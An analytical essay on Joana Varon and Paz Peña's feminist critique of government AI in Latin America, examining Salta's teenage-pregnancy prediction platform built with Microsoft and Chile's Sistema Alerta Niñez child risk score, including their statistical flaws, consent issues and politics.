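# Joana Varon and Paz Peña on AI in Latin American public services: the cases of Salta and Chile

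## Varon, Peña and their framework for judging public-sector AI

Joana Varon and Paz Peña are Latin American researchers who study how governments use automated systems on people who depend on public services. Since 2019 they have argued that many of these systems, which officials present as modern and neutral, monitor poor families more closely without addressing the causes of poverty. They base most of this argument on two cases. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government worked with Microsoft on a platform to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. In Chile, the government commissioned Sistema Alerta Niñez (SAN, the Childhood Alert System), which scores children by their risk of having their rights violated.

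### The authors and their texts

Varon founded and directs Coding Rights, which the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2022) calls a Brazilian-based think tank. Peña is an independent researcher in Santiago, Chile. She spent eight years as director of advocacy at Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation whose study of SAN she and Varon cite.

In an early work, *Consent to our Data Bodies* (2019), Peña and Varon applied feminist debates about consent to data protection and to the "I agree" button. Later that year they wrote about Salta in *Decolonising AI* (2019), a chapter for the digital rights publication Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch). The chapter raised three concerns about anti-poverty systems in the region. First, officials use poor people's data to assign them an identity that they cannot renegotiate. Second, the affected communities take no part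 in the design. Third, governments buy or build the systems with companies or universities, in what Peña and Varon call "neoliberal consortiums". They describe their approach as transfeminist, meaning a feminism that resists the use of women's movements to justify excluding people by gender, migration, race or class.

Varon and Peña widened the inquiry to Latin America with the website notmy.ai. The site's core is a research report for the Feminist Internet Research Network, which APC leads and the International Development Research Centre funds. The network published the first edition, *Not My A.I.*, in 2021 and a reissue, *Not My AI*, in 2022, with the same mapping of projects and framework. The report also contains the long case studies of Salta and Chile. Its stated goal is to develop arguments for advocacy with feminist and human rights groups, which is relevant to how Varon and Peña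 chose their cases.

*Artificial intelligence and consent* (Varon and Peña, 2021), published in *Internet Policy Review* in December 2021, argues that consent means little when a family loses a benefit by refusing. *Not My A.I* (Varon and Peña, 2022), a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center, followed in October 2022. It summarises the project's findings and extends the criticism to universal human rights frameworks, because "Rights are not universally accessed." *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos* (Varon and Egaña Rojas, 2024) goes further and questions whether feminists should use the term "artificial intelligence" for their own technology at all.

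### The digital welfare state and the predictive risk model

The background to all of these texts is the digital welfare state, a term that Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, brought into policy debate in 2019. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* described social protection that increasingly runs on digital data and on technologies that "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Risk scoring is one of several uses he covers, and APC's summary of the report also mentions digital identification, eligibility checks, the calculation and payment of benefits, and fraud detection. Alston also objected to governments' motives. Statewatch's *World stumbling zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia* quotes his view that governments all too often really want to slash welfare spending,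 set up intrusive surveillance and generate private profit.

His evidence came from visits to the United Kingdom and the United States and from 60 submissions from 34 countries, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of Public Services and the Risks to Human Rights*. Varon and Peña acknowledge that Latin America fits this picture imperfectly, because most countries in the region never had a welfare state to digitise. In the Latin American context, they therefore use the term for a doctrine, which they associate with the World Bank, that treats poverty as a risk attached to individuals and caseworkers as the protectors of people "at risk". If they are right about this difference, British and American examples can suggest what to look for in Salta or Santiago but cannot replace local evidence.

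The main tool in their two cases is the predictive risk model, a statistical model that scores people by their estimated chance of a future event. Developers build it from old records. For SAN, they studied the past of children whose rights had already been violated and looked for family conditions that came before the violation. Developers generally compare such histories with those of people to whom the event never happened, and the software gives more weight to the recorded facts that best separate the two groups. Officials can then use the model to score everyone in their databases, perhaps once a month. Staff use the scores to rank cases they already know about, or to contact families who have never asked for help.

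In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 children will suffer the event that a score is meant to predict, and staff can visit 1,000 families. If they choose the families with the highest scores, they reach 250 of the 500 children, five times the roughly 50 they would reach by choosing at random. Yet three in four visits go to families where the event would not have happened, and half of the children who needed a visit do not get one. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how much a visit helps or harms a family, and the model contains no information about that.

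The developers can also use only recorded events. If officials keep fuller files on poor families than on rich ones, more of the known cases will come from poor families, and some of the apparent difference in risk will be due to record-keeping. A condition that precedes the event also doesn't necessarily cause it. Bad housing may help predict a violation of a child's rights, even if a caseworker's visit can't improve the housing.

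### The mapping of April 2021

Varon and Peña looked for cases through desk research and a questionnaire sent to digital rights networks in the region. By April 2021 they had found 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. The projects covered the judicial system, education, policing, social benefits and public health, and several were pilots or at an early stage. Varon and Peña included projects likely to harm gender equality and worsen the inequalities that intersect with it, such as those of race and class. They did not mean the list to be complete because, they explain, many governments in the region publish little about such projects, and press announcements full of promises are hard to follow up.

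A list like this can show that governments in six countries were already testing or using automated decisions in sensitive services, and it is a reasonable way to find cases for closer study. It cannot show how often public-sector AI does harm, because only projects judged likely to cause harm were included. APC obscured this limit when it announced the research, writing that "In 24 of the projects mapped, research found likely harmful implications". That wording could suggest that the researchers found the 24 in a larger pool of projects, which the Feminist Internet Research Network report does not describe. "Likely" is also the researchers' own forecast, which for the early pilots could hardly have been based on results.

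Researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá have since counted public-sector AI systems much more widely, without selecting for harm. In mid-2025, *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez et al., 2025) listed 772 systems in 25 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories. Of these, 327 had a prediction function and 54% handled personal data. By early 2026, *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (Gutiérrez, 2026) listed 929 systems, 721 of them in operation. At the project's first anniversary, the university put the total at more than 1,000.

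Of the 721 operating systems, 163 are in citizen security, 131 in justice, 62 in health and 46 in education. These are the four largest sectors in the count, and they correspond roughly to four of the five fields that Varon and Peña had named. Social inclusion, the nearest match for the fifth, has 22 systems, or about 3%. The 2021 mapping therefore identified areas where governments use AI heavily, but Varon and Peña took their two detailed cases from the overlap of education and social benefits, a fairly small part of the whole. The comparison is loose, since the categories differ and the later count includes systems that did not exist in 2021.

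### The seven categories

Varon and Peña judge AI systems using what they call the oppressive AI framework. Its seven categories come partly from a review of critical literature and partly from the Salta and Chilean cases, so those cases cannot serve as an independent test of it.

Varon and Peña's account of *surveillance of the poor* follows Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about the United States. Eubanks sees automated welfare systems as the latest in a long line of institutions that contain, monitor and punish poor people. Varon and Peña add that this monitoring by the state falls particularly on poor women.

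*Embedded racism* means that a system can create or maintain racial exclusion even when nobody intends it. Varon and Peña cite the UN rapporteur on racism, Tendayi Achiume, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019), which describes new tools that reproduce old injustices even though people consider them more objective. The strongest evidence here is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. They found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women and the lowest for light-skinned men. A face classifier differs greatly from a score that a ministry calculates from administrative files, so the study doesn't show that welfare models make unequal errors, but it is a reason to check each one for them.

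Varon and Peña call a system *patriarchal by design* if it sorts everyone into two genders or builds in old stereotypes about gender and sexuality. Their sources include a 2021 paper by Nenad Tomasev and colleagues on how debates about algorithmic fairness had left out sexual orientation and gender identity, and a study by Varon and Mariah Rafaela Silva of facial recognition in Brazilian public services. Varon and Silva found that the authorities published little about accuracy and did not break down errors by group.

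*Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories* is the broadest category. Its core is data extractivism, the taking of people's data as a free raw material. Varon and Peña follow Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias in comparing this to colonial appropriation. Drawing on Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), who apply decolonial theory to AI, they distinguish algorithmic oppression (the subordination of one group to the privilege of another) from exploitation (institutions and companies taking advantage of already marginalised people) and dispossession (the concentration of power in a few hands). The category also includes the physical side of computing, such as lithium mining in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile.

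In Varon and Peña's framework, *automation of neoliberal policies* means using software to shrink welfare budgets, reduce the number of beneficiaries and attach intrusive conditions to help. They draw mainly on Alston. Their complaint centers on targeting, which means giving social benefits only to people whom the state selects as needy instead of guaranteeing them to everyone. This is an objection to a policy more than to a technology, since a ministry can also ration benefits with paper forms. A critic of SAN who accepts targeting will need other grounds.

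For *precarious labour*, Varon and Peña use Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's term "ghost work", which refers to badly paid work such as labelling images and cleaning databases. This category is the least useful for understanding a particular welfare system, because much commercial AI depends on such work but a risk model that uses a ministry's own records may need little of it. Somebody still has to enter and clean those records, however.

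The category *Lack of transparency* draws on a 2018 warning by the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, that government algorithms without outside oversight can threaten civil liberties. Citing Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, Varon and Peña add that publishing the code is not enough, because a system also includes the people and institutions around it. Later evidence supports this category. In 2026 Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* reported that Chile's Transparency Council had found gaps in the available information when it reviewed automated central government systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services. In Colombia, Gutiérrez and colleagues found public information on results for only 23% of the automated decision systems they had recorded.

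The framework does not weight its categories or set a threshold. A user marks which categories apply and forms a judgement. Varon and Peña describe it as a work in progress for people to adapt to their own setting. They think a system is "pretty likely" to count as oppressive unless it is meant to expose the powerful or its users take part in developing it. By that rule, most predictive welfare systems would start out under suspicion.

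### Why they put fairness second

Varon and Peña acknowledge that computer scientists have tried to define fairness mathematically and that many organisations have issued ethical principles for AI. They cite a 2020 review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which found that such documents converge on eight themes, including privacy, accountability, transparency, non-discrimination and human control. They object that none of the eight starts from power. The principles are guidance on how to build a system well, and a government has usually decided to build one before it applies them. The Feminist Internet Research Network report puts other questions first: "Why build it?", at whose request, who profits, who loses, and whether anyone should develop the system at all.

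A hypothetical model that predicted teenage pregnancy equally well for rich and poor girls would pass a test of equal accuracy. The test would not address why a government wants a list of girls' names when it could offer sex education and contraception to all of them. Varon and Peña hold that such a project has no bias to correct or fairness to reach, because it fails on this question, which comes first.

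Varon and Peña are right that an accuracy test cannot answer the question "Why build it?", but the contrast is less sharp than they make it. Human rights law already includes a version of that question, in the test of whether an interference with privacy is necessary and proportionate. Some of their best evidence also comes from the tradition they put second. Buolamwini and Gebru's study is an audit of unequal error rates, and Varon and Peña's case against the Salta platform relies on a statistical critique by computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires. An official who believes that a risk score will help children already has her own answer to "Why build it?", and she may reconsider it only if she sees evidence that the score does not work.

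## Salta: a platform to predict teenage pregnancy

Salta is a largely rural province in northern Argentina, with one of the country's largest Indigenous populations. About 45% of its people live in poverty, and teenage pregnancy is common. In 2017, mothers under 19 gave birth to 4,914 children there, more than 18% of all births, according to official statistics cited in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023).

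The province's Ministry of Early Childhood responded with the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention), or Salta platform. Accounts of it often conflate a system for collecting and sharing data on poor households with two predictive models, one for teenage pregnancy and one for school dropout. Varon and Peña date the data system to a pilot in 2015. The ministry developed the models with Microsoft under an agreement that Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that studies algorithms, dates to June 2017.

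### How the platform worked

The best description of the data collection comes from a 2017 interview with the minister, Carlos Abeleira, and his brother Pablo, the ministry's technology coordinator. Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023) use it to reconstruct the process in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*. "Territorial agents" interviewed people in their homes and recorded the GPS position. Other staff checked the agents' photographs, videos and sound recordings. An official could then click on a house and see the babies, children and pregnant women who lived there. During the interview Abeleira opened a file at random, that of a pregnant 16-year-old. It covered her medical treatments, her schooling, the water she drank and the risk levels of the people she lived with. Several organisations gathered data through the same app and could each see only their own records, while the government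 could see all of them.

The models' data came mainly from low-income districts of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017. The survey reached just under 300,000 people, according to Pedace and colleagues, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. Heads of household gave consent for minors. Eticas Foundation reports up to 80 variables, on subjects such as health, education, work and housing. The variables journalists identified in 2018 included age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, neighbourhood, household size, hot water in the bathroom and whether the head of the household had dropped out of school. The journalists found none on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence.

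The developers used a boosted decision tree. A decision tree uses a series of questions, such as whether a girl is over 15 or whether her home has hot water, to sort people into groups in which pregnancy is more or less common. Boosting builds many trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their results. The model listed girls by name, with a probability of pregnancy for each.

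Microsoft's representative said the algorithms would warn the government about people at risk so it could work on prevention. The Abeleiras described broader goals, including monitoring individual cases and drawing up personal plans for problems such as child undernutrition. Neither the company nor the ministry explained what would happen to a girl with a high score. Pedace and colleagues cite an interview in which the official in charge spoke of strengthening families. When the interviewer asked about sex education and contraceptives, he said only that his team passed the results to the relevant departments.

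Facundo Davancens, a Microsoft developer, described the method in November 2017 on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Microsoft and the ministry presented the project in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018. It attracted little attention until 11 April, when the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, appeared on a popular television programme. He said that, five or six years ahead, the technology could identify by name and address girls who were "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy".

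### What the 86% measured

El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* (May 2018) described Davancens's post as the only public document on the predictive system. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires's Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) examined it that year. *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), an English version of their critique, reports "serious technical and conceptual errors".

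The first error in Salta was that the evaluation data included training data. Developers normally set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then check its predictions on the part they set aside. A boosted tree can fit its training records very closely, including accidental details that apply to no one else, so it can score well on those records without predicting new cases well. The laboratory concluded that the reported results were heavily inflated.

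The answers about pregnancy were also unreliable. Luciana Ferrer, one of the researchers, pointed out that many teenagers would not feel safe telling an interviewer about a pregnancy, or about an abortion they had had or wanted. Abortion was then legal in Argentina only after rape or when the mother's health was at risk. Girls from better-off families could more easily end a pregnancy safely without it appearing in the data. The model would therefore learn to predict recorded pregnancies rather than all pregnancies.

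The most basic problem was that the survey recorded each girl's living conditions at the same time as whether she was or had ever been pregnant. From such data a model can learn what distinguishes girls who have already been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers would have needed to record the conditions of girls who had never been pregnant and then follow them for five years. Some of the variables may even have been results of pregnancy, since having a baby makes a girl's household larger. And because the data dated from 2016 and 2017, nobody could have checked a five-year forecast by April 2018.

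No public account defines the 86%, but other published figures help to interpret it. Pablo Abeleira said the model had a "level of precision" of almost 90% in a pilot in the city of Salta, which describes the model as a whole and not any one girl. Eticas Foundation gives a false positive rate of 15%, which usually means that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the girls with no recorded pregnancy and correctly passed over the other 85%. The 86% was most likely a similar score. It would show how well the model separated two groups of girls in a flawed test, but would not directly measure a girl's chance of becoming pregnant later.

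Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 12,000 girls will become pregnant as teenagers. Suppose also that the model is right about 86% of these girls (its sensitivity) and about 86% of the others (its specificity). It flags 1,032 of the 1,200 who will become pregnant and misses 168. It also flags 1,512 of the 10,800 who won't. The ministry receives a list of 2,544 girls. A girl on this list has a 41% chance of becoming pregnant, less than half the chance Urtubey implied.

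A list with a 41% hit rate would be four times better than choosing girls at random, and it could be useful if the ministry had good help to offer. But the example assumes the 86% is correct. If a clean test showed that both rates were 70%, the list would grow to 4,080 names and its hit rate would fall to 21%.

Urtubey's claim, taken literally, is also very hard to reconcile with the 15% false positive rate. Even if the model had found every pregnant girl, 86% of the flagged girls could have been pregnant only if nearly half of all the girls in the survey were.

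Ferrer told El Cronista that the work was badly done, "if it is true" that the ministry used the method in the post, and that careful work could do better. She was right to add that condition, because the system in use may have differed from the published version. Unlike Varon and Peña, she did not reject prediction in principle. A competent team could correct the faulty test quickly, but predicting the future would take years of new data, and it is hard to see how a state survey could get frank answers about abortion from girls in a province where officials campaigned against it.

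### Girls, boys and sexual violence

Five days after the broadcast, feminist activists published an open letter asking whether the system was artificial intelligence or a patriarchal trick. Varon and Peña developed this criticism. In the Feminist Internet Research Network report, they object that the government used "a database composed only of female data", which in their view blames girls for pregnancies that also involve a boy or a man.

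The claim about the database is probably wrong. Davancens wrote that his team had data on more than 200,000 residents of the city of Salta, of whom more than 12,000 were females aged 10 to 19. These girls made up about 6% of the records, and a survey of whole households would almost certainly have included boys and men. However, journalists reported in 2018 that the ministry had not sought information from males. Both accounts could be true if the agents surveyed households and the developers then used only the girls' records for the pregnancy model.

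On that reading, Varon and Peña are right about the model, and the correction strengthens their objection, because the ministry would have had data on boys and decided that it didn't need them. Scoring only girls can be defended on technical grounds, since a household survey can record whether a girl has been pregnant but will rarely identify the father, who may be an adult living elsewhere. That is no reason to leave boys out of prevention. The Sociedad Argentina de Pediatría, the country's paediatric society, recommends sex education from childhood for boys as well as girls, but Salta's officials named no measure for boys.

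The data covered girls as young as ten, and Varon and Peña argue that pregnancy at that age can only result from sexual violence. Argentina's national childhood agency also states that a pregnancy before the age of 13 is by definition the result of abuse (SENAF, 2021). For these girls, then, the model was predicting the consequence of a crime from facts such as household size and whether the home had hot water, with no information about violence.

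Varon and Peña call such a calculation brutal. Child protection workers do estimate the risk of abuse, though, and a warning could in principle help them protect a child. But the ministry presented the score as a risk of pregnancy and described no protective response. The score could also have directed attention to the wrong person. A girl's abuser may live in her home and may be the head of household who consented to the interview.

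### The platform and the abortion debate

Urtubey gave his television interview in the week that Argentina's Congress opened hearings on legalising abortion, which he opposed. The broadcasters showed him on a split screen beside live footage of an abortion rights protest. Varon and Peña argue that the promise of prediction "was the perfect excuse" for opponents to call safe abortion laws unnecessary. On this reasoning, if the state could find the girls in advance, it could prevent the pregnancies and therefore the abortions.

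Hagerty and colleagues take Varon and Peña to mean that the technology had the explicit ideological purpose of countering the abortion bill. The dates do not support so strong a claim. The household system was running by 2016, the Microsoft agreement dates from June 2017, and Davancens published the method that November, all before the hearings. Varon and Peña themselves write about how opponents of abortion could use the system, a claim that is easier to defend. The evidence for it is still indirect, since neither they nor Hagerty and colleagues quote an official or activist who argued that prediction made legal abortion unnecessary.

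The politics of the people involved were clear well before 2018. A 2012 law in Salta restricted legal abortion further than national law did. Urtubey repealed it in 2018 after a national outcry over the obstacles to an abortion faced by a ten-year-old girl whose stepfather had raped her. Carlos Abeleira said in 2019 that his ministry "defends children from their conception". The project's partners included Fundación CONIN, a charity against child malnutrition whose founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, campaigned against abortion, contraception and sex education in schools.

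These views may explain why nobody asked about contraception. But the developers may simply have reused a poverty survey that other people had designed for other purposes. UNICEF helped develop the platform's social indicators, which is evidence against a single conservative plan. No published planning document shows which explanation is right.

### A continuation of eugenics?

Hagerty and colleagues read the platform as a continuation of puericultura, a theory of child-rearing that Argentine doctors adopted from the Paris physician Adolphe Pinard in the early twentieth century. Its supporters believed that parents pass acquired traits on to their children, and that a state could therefore improve its population by supervising mothers, without the sterilisations common in northern European and American eugenics. Officials inspected homes and kept records on mothers' health. In 1934 reformers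 proposed "eugenic fertility records" that would list women's race, colour and religion.

CONIN is the main link between that history and the platform. Albino named a book after the nineteenth-century slogan "to govern is to populate", and in his 2018 testimony against the abortion bill he called Argentina "dangerously empty". A 2016 ministry video shows CONIN staff at kitchen tables, entering families' details into tablets and measuring children's heads. The narrator says that a mother named Marta never asked for help with her sick son, and that Microsoft's system produced an alert from his data. Pablo Abeleira says that in some places officials can share information with "priests, police, teachers and tribal leaders".

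The video is about a related system that Microsoft and CONIN developed. Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that the system's connection to the pregnancy model is unclear, and they don't know how far Albino was involved or whether CONIN staff were the "territorial agents". They claim only that there is continuity in ideas and practices, not direct descent.

The comparison fits the platform's methods better than its aim. Supporters of puericultura wanted more births, while the ministry wanted to prevent some. Hagerty and colleagues could reply that the movement cared about the "quality" of the population as well as its size, as Albino does. But home visits and files on mothers are also normal in public health programmes unrelated to eugenics, so the resemblance alone proves little. The history is more useful for explaining why officials could see a register of poor girls as an ordinary response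 to teenage pregnancy.

### What is known about prevention

Salta had neglected a more obvious response to teenage pregnancy, comprehensive sex education. A 2006 national law required it in schools, but the province did not provide it until at least 2018. Lack of contraception is also closely tied to teenage pregnancy. According to the Sociedad Argentina de Pediatría, 88.3% of girls who became pregnant before the age of 15 had used no contraceptive method, as had 77.2% of those who did so between 15 and 19. The ministry's data left out both sex education and contraceptive use.

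In 2018 the national government began Plan ENIA, a programme to prevent unintended teenage pregnancy. It trained teachers in sex education, placed health advisers in schools and community centres, and supplied contraceptives, especially long-acting ones. The government chose 36 districts in Buenos Aires province and the north of the country, where teenage pregnancy was most common. The plan was also targeted, but by district, so it needed no list of girls' names.

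The Inter-American Development Bank, which supported the plan, reports that births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 in the selected districts fell from 58.8 in 2018 to 32.4 in 2020. If these districts had followed the trend elsewhere, the rate would have been 38.6. The bank credits the plan with the difference of 6.2, slightly under a quarter of the total fall.

This is moderately good evidence. The two groups of districts had followed similar trends from 2012 to 2017, which makes the comparison more credible. But the government chose districts with high rates, which had more room to fall. Teenage births were also already dropping steeply across Argentina, for reasons the bank says still need study, and the result is not specific to Salta. Still, this is far more evidence than the ministry ever published about the effects of its platform.

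Surveys and birth rates reveal little about how these pregnancies happen. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* ("The paediatrician told me I was pregnant"), a 2026 study by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), examines early unintended pregnancy in Salta, starting from the girls' own experiences. The researchers describe motherhood that most of the girls had not chosen or had been unable to prevent. This is very different from being "predestined" to become pregnant, and it suggests that a useful programme would have to find out what kept a girl from choosing or preventing pregnancy, including whether someone had coerced her.

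### Export, Projeto Horus and the platform today

Varon and Peña write that the system spread to the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego and to La Guajira in Colombia. Eticas Foundation describes the same governments, and the province of Tucumán, as only negotiating to adopt it. They may disagree partly because "the platform" can mean either the household data system or the pregnancy model. A Salta government press release that Varon and Peña cite reported in May 2016 that Tierra del Fuego was using the platform. That was a year before the Microsoft agreement, so it must refer to the household data system.

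The Brazilian case is better documented because Varon and Peña obtained official answers through freedom of information requests. In September 2019 Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship and Microsoft signed an agreement for Projeto Horus, a six-month trial that drew on the work in Salta. The first test city was Campina Grande, in the poor north-east, and representatives of Salta's ministry attended the opening meeting. Officials wanted to detect "situations of social vulnerability" for Criança Feliz (Happy Child), a programme for young children, which was a different purpose from the pregnancy model's. They listed three data sources, including Cadastro Único, the national register of low-income families.

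Neither party paid the other under the agreement. Microsoft accepted no responsibility for losses or damages, or for whether the project would deliver an effective solution. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts, but here the ministry bore the risk of a test that used poor families' data. The work plan made both parties responsible for evaluating the results. In December 2020, however, the ministry told Varon and Peña that it had no information on the margin of error, and that it could not provide data on effectiveness because Criança Feliz was not using the technology. Microsoft's representative cancelled an interview after Varon and Peña sent their questions.

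Varon and Peña call the trial digital colonialism and ask whether Microsoft used poor Brazilians' data to train its own systems. The Feminist Internet Research Network report contains no evidence that it did. The official answers establish a narrower but still serious point, that a national government agreed to test a system on records about poor children and could not produce any results a year later.

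In 2018, researchers at the World Wide Web Foundation urged Salta's ministry to publish a technical report, measure the platform's impact and explain how the model was supposed to reduce teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of these, according to Hagerty and colleagues. The provincial government changed hands in 2019, and Pedace and colleagues write that the grand announcements appear to have stopped since then. Varon and Peña still described the system as in use in their 2022 report, but gave no recent evidence of this. It remains unknown whether the province formally shut the system down and what happened to the files on more than 12,000 girls.

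## Chile: a risk score for children

President Sebastián Piñera announced Chile's system on 11 March 2018, his first day in office and a month before Urtubey's broadcast about Salta. He wanted a "Childhood Alert" to find children who had dropped out of school, left home, taken drugs or committed a first crime, so that the state could reach them sooner. The plan also included an Undersecretariat for Children and a network of Local Childhood Offices. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, sees these measures as part of a longer reaction against the "hands-off" government of the Pinochet era, which had left children with weak legal and institutional protection.

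Matías Valderrama's report for Derechos Digitales, *The Child Alert System* (2021), reconstructs how the promise became Sistema Alerta Niñez (SAN). Key ministry officials refused to be interviewed, so he used tender documents, freedom of information requests and the developers' own report.

### The tender

Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology, had led work on predictive risk models for child protection in New Zealand and the United States. In May 2018 a public innovation laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez invited her to Santiago, where she met staff of the Ministry of Social Development. The ministry published its tender on 6 September, and a week later she spoke at a seminar the laboratory organised with the ministry. The two universities then submitted the only bid and won the contract in October for 159 million pesos (about US$231,000).

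The bidders' experience counted for 60% of the marks and their proposed method for 20%. Ethics and transparency counted for none, and the ministry left the winner to identify the ethical problems. Valderrama thinks the process was tailored to one bidder. The timing supports his view, but few teams anywhere had built such a model, so a single bid was not surprising. The developers reviewed seven foreign precedents, including two by Vaithianathan's own team and the Salta pregnancy model.

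### What the model predicts

The developers started with records on 3.9 million children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016. They then checked which of these children came into contact with SENAME over the next two years. SENAME was the national service for child protection and youth justice at the time. The developers used this contact as a proxy for a violation of the child's rights, which no database records directly.

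Contact with SENAME could range from a parenting programme to a children's home. The developers tested several definitions and got the best results for "separation", meaning a child had been removed from the family by court order or held in youth detention. Most of their analysis concerns this outcome. A model trained on it estimates how likely the authorities are to take a child away, so its estimates don't cover unreported abuse.

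For each child the developers assembled 280 variables:

| Source | Variables |
|---|---|
| SENAME programmes used by the child or family | 75 |
| Ministry of Education | 57 |
| Chile Crece Contigo, a programme for pregnancy and early childhood | 39 |
| Census data on the area around the home | 37 |
| Social Registry of Households | 32 |
| Crime near the home | 24 |
| Civil registry | 16 |

More of the variables describe mothers than fathers, largely because Chile Crece Contigo collects more information about mothers. Many entries were blank. Judging by the averages in the developers' data dictionary, about two-thirds of the children had no neighbourhood crime or census data. The developers replaced missing values with zeros and marked where they had done so.

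The developers chose LASSO regression, which adds up weighted factors and reduces the weights of weak predictors to zero. It performed about as well as more complex methods and is easier to interpret. Unlike Salta's developers, they kept a third of the children out of the training data and tested the model on them.

The LASSO models' AUC ranged from about 0.88 to 0.95. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen child who was later separated higher than one who wasn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more practical measure is the share of separated children who were among the 5% with the highest scores. For the single model covering all ages, this share ranged from 68.5% for children under four to 77.5% for those aged 14 and 15.

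These are strong results, but they don't mean that most children on the list were in danger. Valderrama points out that the developers published no false positive rate. Suppose that one child in 100 will be separated from their family within two years. Among 100,000 children aged 6 to 13, the top 5% would be 5,000 children. At the reported rate of 74.3%, they would include 743 of the 1,000 who will be separated. The other 4,257, or 85% of the list, would stay with their families. Some of those families might still welcome help, so visiting them could still be useful.

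The developers also checked whether the score was related to children's deaths from any cause. Among children aged four and five, the 5% with the highest scores included 4.8% of those who died, which is no better than chance. Among those aged 14 and 15, they included 25.2% of deaths. This is a weak test of whether the model detects abuse, since many deaths result from illness or accidents, but it shows that a score that predicts separation well can miss other serious harm.

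The model was also probably less accurate for eligible children than the headline figures suggest, though by how much is unknown. The Local Childhood Offices were meant to prevent first violations and excluded children already in the SENAME network or the courts, so the model was tested partly on children the offices would not take on. SENAME records were among the best predictors, and when the developers left out the SENAME variables, the top 5% included only 40% to 63% of the separated children. The ministry did not disclose which version it adopted or how well it performed in use.

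### What an office does with a score

The tender required a model that the ministry could run at least once a month. The ministry sends each office a list of local children in order of risk. The office's coordinator assigns cases to case managers, who each handle at least 40 at a time. They must try three times within ten working days to contact the family. If the family can't be found or declines, the coordinator moves to the next child on the list.

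If the family accepts, the case manager visits the home and completes a standard assessment that covers areas such as safety, parenting and health. The manager and the family then agree on a care plan, which lasts up to four months and connects them to benefits and services. Some families also receive family therapy. The manager repeats the assessment at the end and follows the family for up to six months.

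The consent form authorises the ministry to use data "necessary for the targeting of services" but doesn't mention a predictive score. Families see the form only after the ministry has scored their children, so their consent can cover at most what happens after the scoring.

The pilot began in 2019 in 12 municipalities. By the end of January 2020 it had reached 1,529 families and 1,765 children, and by that August the ministry reported 3,354 children. Officials told Valderrama that the score was one input among several, alongside alerts from local professionals and from Chile Crece Contigo. A coordinator could also depart from the order of the list. Yet by the officials' own figures for November 2020, the predictive model had identified 56.8% of the children then receiving help, compared with 32% for Chile Crece Contigo and 11.2% for local professionals.

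### Targeting and "social licence"

Chile has targeted social benefits since the Pinochet dictatorship. By law, the ministry is responsible for defining the tools used to target social programmes (Ministerio de Desarrollo Social, *Decreto 22*, 2015). Every month it ranks the households in its registry by income and other attributes (Diario Oficial, 2021). The undersecretary in charge of SAN compared it to this ranking when the government commissioned it.

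Varon and Peña accept the comparison but object to what it implies. In their view, SAN automates the rationing of help and treats poverty as a symptom of individual families. Valderrama argues that calling SAN "targeting" obscures how it differs from a ranking by income. The ranking describes a household's present situation, while SAN predicts a rare future event. The two criticisms are compatible, because officials can use a new kind of prediction to ration help as they did before.

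The details of SAN partly support Varon and Peña. The model uses data on neighbourhood crime and deprivation, but the response is a plan for an individual family. However, case managers connect families to benefits, and offices must record which services their area lacks. SAN also came with new offices and staff, which fits poorly with the idea that governments digitise welfare to cut it.

In their report, the developers use the idea of a "social licence", meaning public acceptance that goes beyond legal permission. They acknowledge that running a predictive model might need separate consent, but consider this less relevant in Chile, where people have for decades let the state use their data to rank households for benefits. This argument is weak because a mother who declares her income to get a subsidy hasn't thereby accepted a forecast about whether her child will be harmed. SAN can also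 draw on a wider government database that includes people who never joined the household registry.

Varon and Peña also criticise the report's advice on "service acceptability", or how to get families to accept help they didn't request. The developers recommend describing the programme in positive terms and starting with newborns. This looks to Varon and Peña like managing families' reactions instead of asking what they want. The advice can be read more kindly, since a letter calling a child "high risk" could frighten or shame parents, and many new parents expect visits from health workers. But positive wording is misleading if it hides the reason for the visit.

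The complaint about consultation is well founded. The developers interviewed a few Chilean experts, including two from Derechos Digitales, but no families. They did advise the ministry to consult more widely, obtain clear consent and let families opt out of the scoring. Valderrama found no sign that the ministry had held the wider consultation, so the ministry bears more of the blame than the developers.

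According to Varon and Peña, the developers also set aside concerns about race. In 2019, a coalition of Chilean children's rights organisations had warned that SAN would impose one cultural norm of family life and stigmatise families who differed from it, especially Indigenous, migrant and poor families. About one in eight people in Chile identified as Indigenous in the 2017 census.

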